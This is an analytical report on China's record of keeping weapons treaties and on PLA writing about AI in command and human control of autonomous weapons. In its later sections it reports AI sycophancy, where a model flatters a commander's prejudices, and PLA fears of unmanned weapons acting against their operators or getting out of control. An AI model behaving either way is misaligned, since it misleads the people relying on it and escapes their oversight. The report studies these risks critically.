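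China's record is best explained as hedging. China supports discussion and general principles but holds back when a text becomes more specific about autonomous weapons or moves closer to negotiation. This lets its diplomats say they favour a treaty without limiting the PLA's options. The clearest sign is China's abstention on the paragraph about "future negotiations", which described what China says it wants.

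China's record since 2025 would look much the same if it firmly opposed binding rules and was content to let Russia and the United States take the blame. As long as those two object first, nobody can observe what China would do if its vote were decisive. This matters for any government that hopes to win over Russia and the United States. If China is hedging, their agreement might persuade it to agree too, since it would be awkward for China to be alone in opposing a treaty it has said it favours. But if China is relying on their objections to block a treaty, their agreement would only lead it to object openly.

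The talks up to 2028 could show whether China wants the negotiation to begin. China could say which of its conditions are still unmet, now that the GGE has agreed on a working characterisation of the weapons. If it keeps adding conditions as states meet the old ones, it does not want the negotiation to begin. It could also propose binding text of its own, above all on its requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time. A Chinese draft of that rule would be much stronger evidence than another vote in the Assembly, because the PLA would have to comply with the rule if other states agreed to it.

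## China's record with earlier weapons treaties

China has joined treaties on blinding lasers, landmines, chemical weapons and biological weapons. It has also signed a ban on nuclear tests, and since 1964 it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. These commitments differ widely in how much China gives up by keeping them and in how easily others could catch it cheating, so some are a better guide than others to how it would treat a rule on autonomous weapons.

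### When states keep such promises

States tend to keep a limit when the weapon is of little use to them, when others would notice cheating, and when others could answer by arming themselves. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a model of a state that has agreed not to arm but could do so in secret. Leaving out a factor for impatience, a deal without inspections can last only if:

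[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret programme produces the weapon in a given period, and d is the chance that the other side's spies and satellites detect a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides gain from having a deal, G is what the cheater gains from having the weapon rather than being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose when the deal collapses, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

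Suppose p is 0.2, S is 10 and k is 1. If the weapon is worth 12 to the cheater, the deal holds even if the other side has no chance of catching the programme early (d is zero). If the weapon is worth 30, that chance must be at least 38 per cent, and if it is worth 50, at least 88 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate how quickly the need for monitoring grows as the weapon becomes more useful.

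Inspectors could raise those odds, but an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where its gates and radars are. Coe and Vaynman argue that this dilemma is the main reason arms control is rare. They write that after the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, the most successful limits covered battleships and other capital ships, which rival navies could count through ordinary espionage.

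The dilemma over nuclear forces is probably worse for China than for the United States, because China's arsenal is smaller and so depends more on the enemy not knowing where it is.

### Blinding lasers

In 2016, China proposed the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a model for regulating autonomous weapons. States adopted this protocol, the United Nations' *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* (1995), in Vienna on 13 October. It took effect in July 1998, and China accepted it that November. It prohibits using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. States may still develop, build and store these lasers, and the protocol does not cover incidental blinding, for instance when a soldier aims a laser at a tank's optics.

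China gave up using and exporting a weapon it was already marketing. In the spring of 1995, the state arms company Norinco showed a "laser disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines and advertised eye injury as one of its main uses, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). This was the ZM-87, a 77-pound laser on a tripod. It could permanently damage eyes at two to three miles, according to The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns*. The United States was at least as close to fielding such weapons, having approved a contract for fifty rifle-mounted prototypes that August.

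Both countries accepted the ban anyway, and it probably did little to weaken their armies, because a soldier who can shoot an enemy gunner or dazzle him for a few minutes gains almost nothing by blinding him permanently.

The protocol has no inspectors. In December 2015 the PLA's own newspaper revealed that Chinese soldiers had laser guns, ostensibly for disabling the optics of drones and armoured vehicles, as Popular Science's *Chinese Soldiers Have Laser Guns* reported. Since then several governments have accused Chinese forces of pointing lasers at people:

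- In May 2018 the Pentagon said that lasers from China's base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen.
- In February 2020 the US Navy accused a Chinese destroyer of aiming a laser at one of its patrol aircraft near Guam.
- In February 2022 Australia accused a Chinese warship of doing the same to an Australian patrol aircraft north of the country.
- In February 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coastguard ship had temporarily blinded crew members on one of its vessels.

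China denied the accusations about aircraft. In the Philippine case, it said its crew had used a hand-held laser speed detector and a green light pointer to measure distance, and had harmed nobody.

Even if every accusation about China's lasers is true, none of the incidents clearly breached the protocol on blinding laser weapons. The protocol covers weapons designed to blind permanently, and these incidents involved temporary effects outside any war. Whether a laser is banned depends on its power and on what its designers intended, and the crew of an aircraft it hits can't determine either. China can therefore keep to the wording of the ban while using lasers to harass people, and other governments can't prove a violation.

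### Landmines

China also accepted the CCW's amended protocol on mines in November 1998. The protocol leaves anti-personnel mines legal but regulates them. They must contain enough metal for a detector to find. Mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must destroy or disable themselves, and armies must fence and mark areas containing longer-lasting ones. China chose to delay the technical requirements for nine years, as the protocol allowed.

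China has stayed out of the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans all anti-personnel mines. Chinese officials say that a country with long land borders needs them for defence. China has given up some old types of mine and some careless ways of laying them, but it has kept other anti-personnel mines.

Other states check compliance mainly by reading the annual reports that each government writes about itself. In its 2025 working paper, China said it had submitted its reports on time and "faithfully fulfilled" its obligations under the convention. Nobody has prominently disputed this, and the usual complaint is that China won't join the full ban. China replies that it has helped more than 40 countries with clearance since 1998 and held nearly 30 international training courses. It also argues for balancing "legitimate military security needs" against humanitarian concerns.

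China has regularly voted for the General Assembly's resolution supporting the Ottawa Convention, which it has no plans to join. A Chinese vote for a future resolution on autonomous weapons would therefore be weak evidence that China would sign a treaty.

China's position on landmines is the closest match to what it proposed in Geneva in 2022. In both cases, it favours rules on how armies use a weapon they value, with each government largely checking its own compliance.

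### Chemical and biological weapons

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, just before it took effect. Both treaties ban developing and possessing the weapons as well as using them, so China formally gave up far more than it did with lasers or mines.

The chemical and biological weapons conventions cover similar weapons but check compliance very differently. Under the chemical convention, governments declare their weapons, former weapons factories and relevant chemical plants to an international organization, which sends inspectors. China declared former production sites and accepts these inspections. A member can also request a short-notice inspection of an undeclared site. The biological convention has no inspectors. Its members can voluntarily submit information forms, but nobody audits them.

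US accusations against China have been more serious under the biological convention. In 2020 the State Department said that China was conducting secret research related to biological weapons and had not disclosed its past offensive work, The Washington Times (2020) reported. In its report on 2021, the department found that China had failed to comply with the biological convention but could not decide whether it had complied with the chemical one, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. The doubt about chemical weapons concerned toxins and pharmaceutical-based agents, which are drugs, such as anaesthetics, that an army could use to incapacitate people.

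The accusations have continued. A US report of April 2024 questioned Chinese military research on marine toxins, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit. The following year's report said that the PLA had continued biological and toxin research with possible military applications and was using AI in that work, according to The Washington Times (2025).

These claims deserve caution because they come from the US government, China's main rival, which keeps much of its evidence classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* argues that the 2020 edition offered little evidence for its charges. Toxin research is also legal when its purpose is defensive, and a laboratory developing an antidote needs the poison. Because the legality of an experiment depends on its purpose, both accusations and denials are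 hard to verify.

China denies ever having had an offensive biological programme and points out that it was itself a victim, since Japan attacked it with biological weapons on a large scale during the Second World War and left chemical munitions behind. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *日遗化武问题是实现“无化武世界”目标的最大现实障碍*, dated 26 November 2026, called those abandoned munitions the biggest practical obstacle to a world without chemical weapons. This complaint is legitimate, because the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges Japan to destroy them, but it does not answer the American complaint. China could better reply that it has called for negotiations on verifying the biological convention, and that the United States walked away from such negotiations in 2001.

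### Nuclear tests and first use

China conducted 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996 and then signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Like the United States, it has never ratified the treaty, which is one reason the treaty has not entered into force. Stopping was a considerable sacrifice for China, because the United States had conducted more than a thousand tests and had far more data for maintaining or improving its warheads. China Daily's *Holding the line* (July 2026) celebrated thirty years of China's testing moratorium as proof of its "restraint, reliability, and responsibility".

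An international network of seismic and other sensors can detect an explosion equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more anywhere, and much smaller ones in some places. Inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force.

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields of hundreds of tons. This was the first direct American accusation that China had violated the test ban (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The State Department had raised concerns in earlier years, but the department's 2020 report did not conclude that China had conducted covert nuclear tests, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Its April 2025 report did not mention such testing in China, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing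 Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

The public evidence is thin. A station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 event near Lop Nur, China's old test site, and a US official called it a probable explosion. The head of the organization that runs the sensor network said it had detected two very small events twelve seconds apart, both far smaller than a 500-ton explosion, and could not tell from this data what caused them. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. International Business Times UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* (2026) quoted a Washington think tank's analysis that satellite images did not settle the question either.

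DiNanno said China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", or setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. American scientists estimated in 2012 that a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-ton test would look like one of 10 to 20 tons. Seismologists might still detect such a test at a site where they have records of earlier explosions for comparison, but they might not be able to identify it.

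China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. A US official said in remarks carried by Newsday that China had also refused to let seismic stations operate as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site. The dilemma that Coe and Vaynman describe gives even an innocent country a reason to refuse, although refusing looks suspicious.

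Later in 2026 the United States and China looked for ways to reduce the uncertainty. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). The following week CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a report that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised first. Such visits, if they take place, would show that China's objection to inspection is negotiable when the other side accepts inspection too.

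The promise not to use nuclear weapons first is even harder to check, since only a war could prove China had broken it. Outsiders can only judge whether China's forces would suit a surprise attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that about 24 of China's 600 warheads are deployed and the rest are in storage, which would make it hard to prepare a large first strike unnoticed. But *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China is producing more warheads for future missiles and aircraft. A bigger arsenal doesn't break the promise, but it makes China more able to break it, so the promise depends more on its leaders' choices.

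### The South China Sea award

In July 2016 a tribunal in The Hague, set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, ruled largely for the Philippines in a case against China. It found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources within the line China draws around most of the South China Sea. The award is binding under the convention, but China, which had refused to take part in the case, declared it "null and void" the same day. The laser incident of February 2023 happened near Second Thomas Shoal, which the tribunal had found to be in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone.

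China's rejection of the 2016 South China Sea ruling is a weaker guide to its behavior on arms control than its record on weapons treaties, because the case concerned territory and resources, over which governments rarely give way. Critics often cite the rejection as proof that China ignores international law when it is inconvenient. China argued that it had never agreed to let a tribunal decide such a dispute, because in 2006 it had excluded several categories of dispute from compulsory settlement. The tribunal rejected that argument, but China disputed its obligation openly, whereas a country that cheats on a weapons treaty normally does so in secret.

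China's response to the award shows how much condemnation its leaders will accept when they think the stakes are high enough. A ruling against a Chinese drone is unlikely to test their willingness in the same way, because the CCW has no court to issue one.

### Calculation or conviction

Scholars disagree about why China keeps the promises it keeps. In *Social States* (2008), Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, argued that signing the nuclear test ban hurt China militarily and that its leaders signed partly because they feared diplomatic isolation. He treated the case as a difficult one for the view that China considers only its military advantage. But Johnston distinguished acting for status from being persuaded that a rule is right, so even on his account, the signature does not show that PLA officers came to think nuclear testing was wrong.

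If monitoring is good enough, as Coe and Vaynman point out, cheating brings an immediate response and states don't need to trust each other's intentions. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded several agreements on that basis. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, therefore goes too far in arguing that China and Russia oppose the kind of stability the United States seeks and that this makes meaningful agreements impossible.

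A more serious doubt is that high compliance with treaties in general may mean only that states sign the ones they would have obeyed anyway, as George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996. China's choice over mines fits this argument well, since it accepted the protocol that let it keep them rather than the treaty that banned them.

China has also answered criticism by saying that a rule was voluntary. In August 2026 the United States criticized China for giving some countries at most two hours' notice of a submarine missile test and giving others no notice. China's disarmament ambassador replied that the notice had been a goodwill gesture and that the code the Americans cited was a voluntary political commitment, according to China Military's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026).

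China's behaviour in secret would be the best evidence of whether it complies out of conviction or calculation, because a state that has absorbed a norm obeys it even when nobody is watching. DiNanno claimed that the PLA hid its tests because it knew they violated China's commitments. If he is right, China cared only about appearing to comply. If he is wrong, China has kept a burdensome promise for thirty years, though perhaps mainly to protect its reputation. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told reporters that proof of a test would severely damage that reputation. Calculation, including concern for reputation, explains more of the record than conviction does. Other governments can therefore give China more reason to comply by finding and publicizing breaches.

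### Where autonomous weapons fit

| Commitment | Military value of what China gave up | Could others see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | Rarely, because it depends on design |
| Landmines | Low, since China kept the weapon | Partly, on the ground after use |
| Chemical weapons | Moderate | Often, with inspectors |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Rarely |
| Nuclear tests | High | Yes if large, doubtful if small |
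| No first use | Potentially high in a crisis | Only once it has happened |
| Human control of autonomous weapons | High when communications fail | Rarely, because it can be a software setting |

The ratings are judgements, but under any reasonable ratings, autonomous weapons resemble the harder cases. Of two identical drones, one could be set to wait for an operator's approval before each attack and the other to attack on its own. A technician could change the setting shortly before launch, so an inspector who examined a drone a week earlier would not know its current setting. To verify the software properly, the inspector would need access to the code that recognizes targets, which an enemy could use to work out how to fool the drone.

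*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that a technology can make arms control harder in two ways. If its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely to detect a violation. Close inspection also exposes more secrets when the technology is spread throughout an army and an economy. Software for navigation and image recognition has both problems.

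Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that everyone learns at once when a secret programme succeeds, which is reasonable for a battleship but not for a software setting. If a state can hide the finished weapon too, the first p drops out of the formula. A deal on the weapon worth 12, which previously needed no monitoring, then needs an 18 per cent chance of early detection. A deal on the weapon worth 50 would fail even if unfinished programmes were certain to be detected.

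Use in war might not reveal a breach either. A burned-out truck looks the same whether a person or a program chose it as a target, and recovering the drone's memory intact would take luck. Other armies could threaten to remove human approval from their own weapons if China did so first, and that threat might restrain China if they could detect the change. Without reliable evidence, a commander who suspects that the PLA has already removed human approval has a reason to do the same rather than wait.

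## What Chinese military writing says about commanders and machines

Outsiders can read what Chinese officers and military scholars publish about AI, though they can't check whether a technician has set a Chinese drone to wait for approval before it attacks. Some writers want software to run an attack from detection to strike, while others insist that a commander must make the final decision. Both views appear in the same newspaper, which belongs to the Central Military Commission (CMC).

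### Which texts carry authority

The most authoritative texts are secret. The CMC sets the military's overall strategy in its "military strategic guidelines", which it has not published in recent years. In November 2020 it issued an outline for joint operations, in which several services fight together. Any rules about who may fire and who must approve it would be in lower-level regulations, which the PLA also keeps secret.

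The PLA's National Defense University uses a textbook, *Science of Military Strategy*, to teach commanders ranked senior colonel and above how to plan and conduct a war. The university released a revised edition in August 2020, and *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) still treated it as current in October 2025. Joel Wuthnow, a researcher at the US National Defense University, compared it with the 2017 edition in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook* (2021). He describes these books as "doctrinal teaching materials" rather than doctrine, the principles by which an army fights, though he thinks their writers probably had access to secret documents. The books are therefore good evidence of what senior officers learn, but weaker evidence of what a brigade has orders to do. A companion textbook, *Science of Campaigns*, covers the level of command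 below strategy, but its latest edition dated from 2006 when Wuthnow wrote.

Generals and scholars publish proposals in *China Military Science*, a leading PLA journal. A proposal there shows that a senior person holds an idea and is free to argue for it in print, but nobody has to follow it.

*PLA Daily* is the CMC's official newspaper. Its authors include brigade officers and people who teach future commanders. In January 2025, for example, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations wrote there about war and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental tasks. The introduction to an English version, *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, gives their affiliations. Nothing appears in the newspaper without institutional authorization, according to Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says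 AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. But the CMC can't have adopted every idea the newspaper prints, because some contradict each other.

### Why PLA theorists want faster machines

PLA theorists describe modern war as a contest between systems. A system includes everything a military needs to find a target and hit it: satellites and radars, the links that carry their data, the staff who choose what to attack, and the weapons. A military can win without sinking every enemy ship if it blinds the enemy's radars or cuts the links, because the enemy then doesn't know where to aim its missiles.

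Both sides try to do this at once, so each wants to complete its own attacks before the other can interrupt them. Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to hitting it a "kill chain". Suppose a satellite spots a warship moving at 30 knots. If it takes 40 minutes to pass on the image, choose a missile and send the order, the ship can move 37 kilometres before anyone fires. Cutting that time to four minutes reduces the distance to less than four kilometres.

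In this invented example, an officer who spends two minutes checking the target takes up a twentieth of the total time in the slow version and half of it in the fast one. The more of the other steps an army automates, the more the officer looks like the bottleneck.

The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* only begins to incorporate AI. Wuthnow found that it describes a "rapid development of military intelligentization" and makes this a goal for most of the services. It also says that the basic form of fighting now combines operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in cyberspace, across the electromagnetic spectrum and in people's minds. A staff trying to follow all of that has more data than it can read, which is another reason to want software. But the book still calls future wars "informationized", with "intelligentized features" that are becoming more apparent. Mayer reads it as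 making intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict, which goes further than that wording.

Later writers have been bolder. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, examined the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023 and found that 132 discussed military AI. Forty dealt with AI in military decisions and 27 with unmanned weapons, so the writers were at least as interested in using AI to help commanders decide as in arming machines.

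Some of the 2023 authors expected AI to enter command in three phases. In the first, a commander asks a language model about similar wars in the past. In the second, the commander gives general guidance and the model writes the reconnaissance plan, the firing plan or the whole operational plan. In the third, AI works through the entire process from planning to combat and, in Takagi's summary, "will dominate battlefield decisionmaking". One argument for expecting the third phase was that AI had outscored most human candidates on the American bar exam and could also surpass most commanders. Another was that one day only AI might defeat an enemy's AI.

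*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organization RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 and found the same interest in speed. Researchers with PLA ties were working on nearly every step of an attack: detecting targets, recognizing flight patterns, tracking ships, guiding weapons in the last stage of flight, planning fire, and predicting what an enemy drone will do.

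In 2025, two authors from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, described a model for assigning strikes that resembles a ride-hailing app. Headquarters issues a live list of targets without saying which unit should attack which. Software compares the available weapons and the damage each could do, assigns the strikes and ends by "autonomously closing the kill chain". The passage that Wang and colleagues quote does not specify who or what adds targets to the list. If an officer does, a person still selects every target and the software only chooses the weapon. If recognition software does, people may have no part in the attack.

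Swarms are the other popular idea. Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District wrote in 2024 about cheap unmanned vehicles, drones and submersibles that divide the work among themselves and overwhelm a defence by numbers. Some authors in Takagi's sample hoped that a swarm would develop a collective intelligence, like a bee colony's, that no single machine could have. Others expected AI that rapidly upgrades itself and uses tactics that defy human common sense.

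Those hopes fit poorly with China's diplomacy. In its 2022 paper for the CCW, China listed learning "in a degree exceeding human expectations" among the five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon. A year later, contributors to the CMC's newspaper described something close to it as an advantage. This did not contradict Chinese policy, because the proposed ban covers only weapons that have all five characteristics, but it shows that at least one of the five appeals to some PLA theorists.

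### The general and the general secretary in summer 2026

*China Military Science* published another call for faster decisions in August 2026. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Engineering University, wrote that algorithms should work out the best plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, citing Bloomberg. He wanted the PLA to work with machines to get ahead of an opponent in understanding the situation, making command decisions and waging psychological warfare.

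Scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology were more cautious in another article in the journal. They proposed improving how people and machines make decisions together, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop plans. The commander would still make the plan, whereas Zhu's proposal could mean that software makes it, although "automating decisions" might also refer to routine tasks such as rerouting ammunition trucks. It is unclear from the news report how far he wanted to go.

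Xi endorsed the general direction in his speech to the Politburo on 30 July. According to the state news agency Xinhua, he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies", rigorous, combat-oriented testing, and the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces. He also called combat capability the ultimate goal of military modernization. The official summary has nothing about human control, which he had stressed at a conference on civilian AI 13 days earlier.

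An officer reading the summary would learn that Xi wants more AI, better testing and political loyalty, but not whether he wants a person to approve each attack. Official summaries leave things out, and Xi may have thought that "absolute leadership" covered that. The request for better testing may be the most restraining part of the speech, since PLA authors had complained for years that the army tested its AI poorly.

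American operations have added to the pressure on China's military to adopt AI. In 2026 a *PLA Daily* commentator cited the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, said that AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point", and urged the army to integrate AI faster. Liu Zhen reported the commentary in the South China Morning Post article *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*.

### "Humans plan and AI executes"

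On 31 December 2024 a writer in *PLA Daily* argued that AI can analyse data, run simulations and suggest actions, but cannot replace a commander, because it lacks self-awareness and cannot take responsibility for what it does. The writer recommended a model in which "humans plan and AI executes" and commanders make the final decisions, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025).

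The slogan protects the commander's control of the plan better than anyone's control of each shot. If a commander orders a swarm to destroy the artillery in a valley and the swarm finds and chooses the guns itself, humans have planned and AI has executed, as the slogan requires. The author also wrote that even autonomous missile defences typically rely on human operators for final decisions. That is too reassuring, because some ships' defensive guns have an automatic mode in which they fire on their own unless the crew stops them.

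Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, measured how often the newspaper prints such statements. He collected more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected the roughly 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. He then searched the full text for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly assigned the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander instead of a machine. Typical phrases were "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop".

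| *PLA Daily* articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Affirm the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Affirming articles as a share of AI articles | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3-fold |
| Link AI to training data, data quality or data governance | 9 | 77 | 8.6-fold |

By 2025 about seven articles a day mentioned AI, and about three a week affirmed the commander's authority. Lim's main point is that articles have kept affirming this authority despite the enthusiasm for AI. Judging by his counts, most writing on AI doesn't mention the principle, but many of those articles probably cover subjects such as warehouses or maintenance, where there is no reason to discuss who gives the order to fire.

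A fairer comparison is with articles that connect AI to command, which Lim says roughly tripled over the same period. The number of articles affirming the principle grew only a little faster, and rounding could account for much of the difference. When PLA writers discussed AI in command, they kept repeating the principle at about the same rate, so the figures don't show that they have become much more insistent on it.

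Lim also found that authors defended human command on operational grounds well over 20 times as often as on grounds of Party control. They argued that someone must bear the risks and responsibility of war and that a machine can't. He warns against reading too much into that ratio, because professional responsibility and Party control are not separate in the PLA. An officer who defends the chain of command is also defending the means by which the Party gives its orders.

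### What the counts miss

Lim acknowledges that his method measures how often the newspaper frames an issue in certain ways, not what each article means. A keyword search can group an article describing the Pentagon's "human-in-the-loop" policy with one whose author demands the same of the PLA. It can miss articles that make the point in unusual words. It also gives a general's long essay the same weight as a passing remark in a report on an exercise.

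It also doesn't show what an author means by a final decision. A commander might approve each target, a list of targets, or an operation in which machines choose the targets. An author could write "the commander decides" about any of these. Lim reports that the newspaper's articles discuss humans in, on and out of the loop as a progression in which commanders give machines limited autonomy but keep the authority to intervene. So the principle allows a weapon to choose its own targets as long as a commander can step in.

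Lim also gives no figure for articles that want AI to act without approval, though he says the idea of AI taking over from commanders gets almost no support in the newspaper. The three phases that Takagi found in the 2023 articles come close to that idea, because they end with AI dominating battlefield decisions. The air defence officers' proposal to close the kill chain autonomously also comes close, although they were writing about assigning strikes, not replacing a general.

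Several writers who defend human command put a time limit on it. According to Takagi, some of the 2023 articles called humans the supreme rulers of the battlefield "for the foreseeable future", or until the "technological singularity", the hypothetical point when AI surpasses human intelligence. Others pointed out that current AI has limitations and therefore cannot completely replace people. An officer who holds that view has reason to keep people in charge today but to reconsider when the software improves. The argument from responsibility is more durable, because even a better algorithm can't be put on trial or held accountable by the Party.

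### What PLA writers fear

PLA authors name many of the dangers that worry foreign critics. In the articles Takagi read, they warned that unmanned weapons could act against their operators' intentions, that biased training data could cause malfunctions, and that fighting could outpace political leaders and escalate into a war nobody intended. Some feared unintended first strikes. Some wrote that AI has no morality or empathy and doesn't understand the laws of war, so it could get out of control and kill innocent people indiscriminately. For that reason, they wanted a human in the loop.

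Other writers complained that the machines are bad at fighting. According to the December 2024 article, AI is inflexible because it works within preset limits, while a human commander can respond to events and exploit an enemy's weakness. The article also raised concerns about errors inside a "black box", meaning software whose reasoning nobody can follow. These objections are more military than moral, but they could have the same effect, since a commander who distrusts a system will want to check its answers.

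Writers in the newspaper often warn about bad data. Lim counted about 340 articles that linked AI to the data it learns from or depends on, 71 of them from the first half of 2026. One writer warned that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets. Others described systems that score well in evaluations but perform badly outside them. In war, the enemy makes this worse with decoys and camouflage, which mix false data with true. Lim adds that no one writing in the newspaper connects bad data to Xi's purges of senior commanders, which give frightened officers a reason to report what their superiors want to hear.

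On 9 June 2026 a *PLA Daily* author warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear even when it is false. According to Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, such a model could reinforce a commander's prejudices and ignore alternatives, increasing the risk of miscalculation, losses and collateral damage. The *PLA Daily* author called this a "severe threat" as the army relied more on automated systems.

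This warning weakens the case for relying on a human decision as the safeguard. Suppose a commander already favours one of five landing beaches and uses a model to compare them. If the model's output favours his beach and understates the danger of the minefield in front of it, he still makes the final decision, and the army can truthfully say that a human was in charge. But his approval adds little protection, because the supposed analysis is only a restatement of his own opinion.

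Wang and colleagues found PLA authors discussing poor data, weak algorithms, commanders who don't understand AI, and enemies who might exploit hidden flaws in the software. But they found little attention to AI acting beyond human control or to the risk of escalation. Takagi, by contrast, says PLA authors discussed both extensively.

The two studies can both be right because they cover different material. Takagi read essays on military theory from a single newspaper in 2023. Wang and colleagues drew heavily on technical journals from 2024 and 2025, and an engineer writing about radar jamming has little reason to discuss how wars escalate. The contrast is therefore poor evidence that the PLA has stopped worrying about escalation. It might mean that the people who worry about it are not the ones designing the systems. The PLA does teach the subject, since the 2020 textbook has whole chapters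 on managing crises and controlling the course of a war, but Wang and colleagues rarely found anyone applying it to AI.

### Aware of the risks and betting anyway

Takagi found that the PLA was betting on AI despite being "deeply aware" of its dangers and limits. The PLA was even aware that its reforms might rest on an overestimate of the technology. His conclusion is more complicated than that of some American experts, who had suggested that Chinese theorists overestimate AI and overlook its weaknesses.

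The 2023 articles contain two arguments for the bet. The first, a technical one, is that a model's abilities may change in kind and not only in degree if it has enough data and artificial neurons. The articles present ChatGPT as proof. If they are right, an army that judges AI by its present faults would prepare for the wrong war. The second is an analogy with London in the early twentieth century, when manure from 300,000 horses covered the streets. Cars then replaced horses, and the problem disappeared without anyone solving it. AI might similarly make many problems of conventional war irrelevant.

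AI models have become far more capable since 2023, which supports the technical argument. The analogy is much weaker, because cars got rid of manure by replacing horses, while faster wars will still involve civilians and politicians who need time to think. Faster AI could easily make unintended escalation worse, as the PLA's own writers pointed out.

Takagi compares the PLA to two historical cases, one a failure and the other a success. The Italian theorist Giulio Douhet thought in the 1920s that bombers alone could break an enemy's will, and the Second World War proved him wrong. In the same decade, German officers developed the ideas about tanks behind Germany's quick defeat of France in 1940, although the French had more and better tanks. Takagi doesn't say which case the PLA resembles, but he thinks it hopes to beat the United States by fighting a new kind of war under rules of its own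 design.

According to Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, PLA researchers regard AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant prospect. They see political risk, bias, unreliability and a shortage of trustworthy data as major obstacles. These problems would delay AI-enabled command, but an army can overcome most of them.

### Doctrine, reassurance or self-defence

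PLA writers could have several motives for repeating that commanders decide. They may be describing how the army intends to fight. The CMC's editors have authorized the statement since at least 2018 and didn't drop it when AI became fashionable. The idea also suits a military with a strong tradition of centralized command, whose officers have often doubted that their AI works. Mayer argues that the 2020 textbook presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions rather than delegate them. That would fit this explanation, but Mayer quotes no passage from the book to support it.

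Lim treats the repetition as evidence of "institutional commitment", not of sincerity. The PLA has committed itself to a general principle in front of its own soldiers, and would have to explain abandoning it. But a newspaper article is not an order, and a commander who ignored one would break no rule that outsiders know of.

The statements seem to be written for Chinese soldiers, who are *PLA Daily*'s main readers, rather than to reassure foreigners. The paper's theory pages also carry articles on using deepfakes and disinformation to manipulate foreign populations. An editor trying to calm foreign governments would have cut those, along with General Zeng's remarks about "instant kills". China's diplomats do benefit when English-language newspapers report that the PLA wants humans in charge, but that looks like a side effect.

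Officers may also be defending their own jobs. Software that writes operational plans competes with the staff who write them now. Lim raises this possibility, noting that defending a commander's prerogatives also protects the officer corps from algorithms or political interference. Nouwens suggests that if corruption persists at the top, the leadership could use AI command tools to bypass officers it considers disloyal, which would give those officers good reason to insist that they are irreplaceable.

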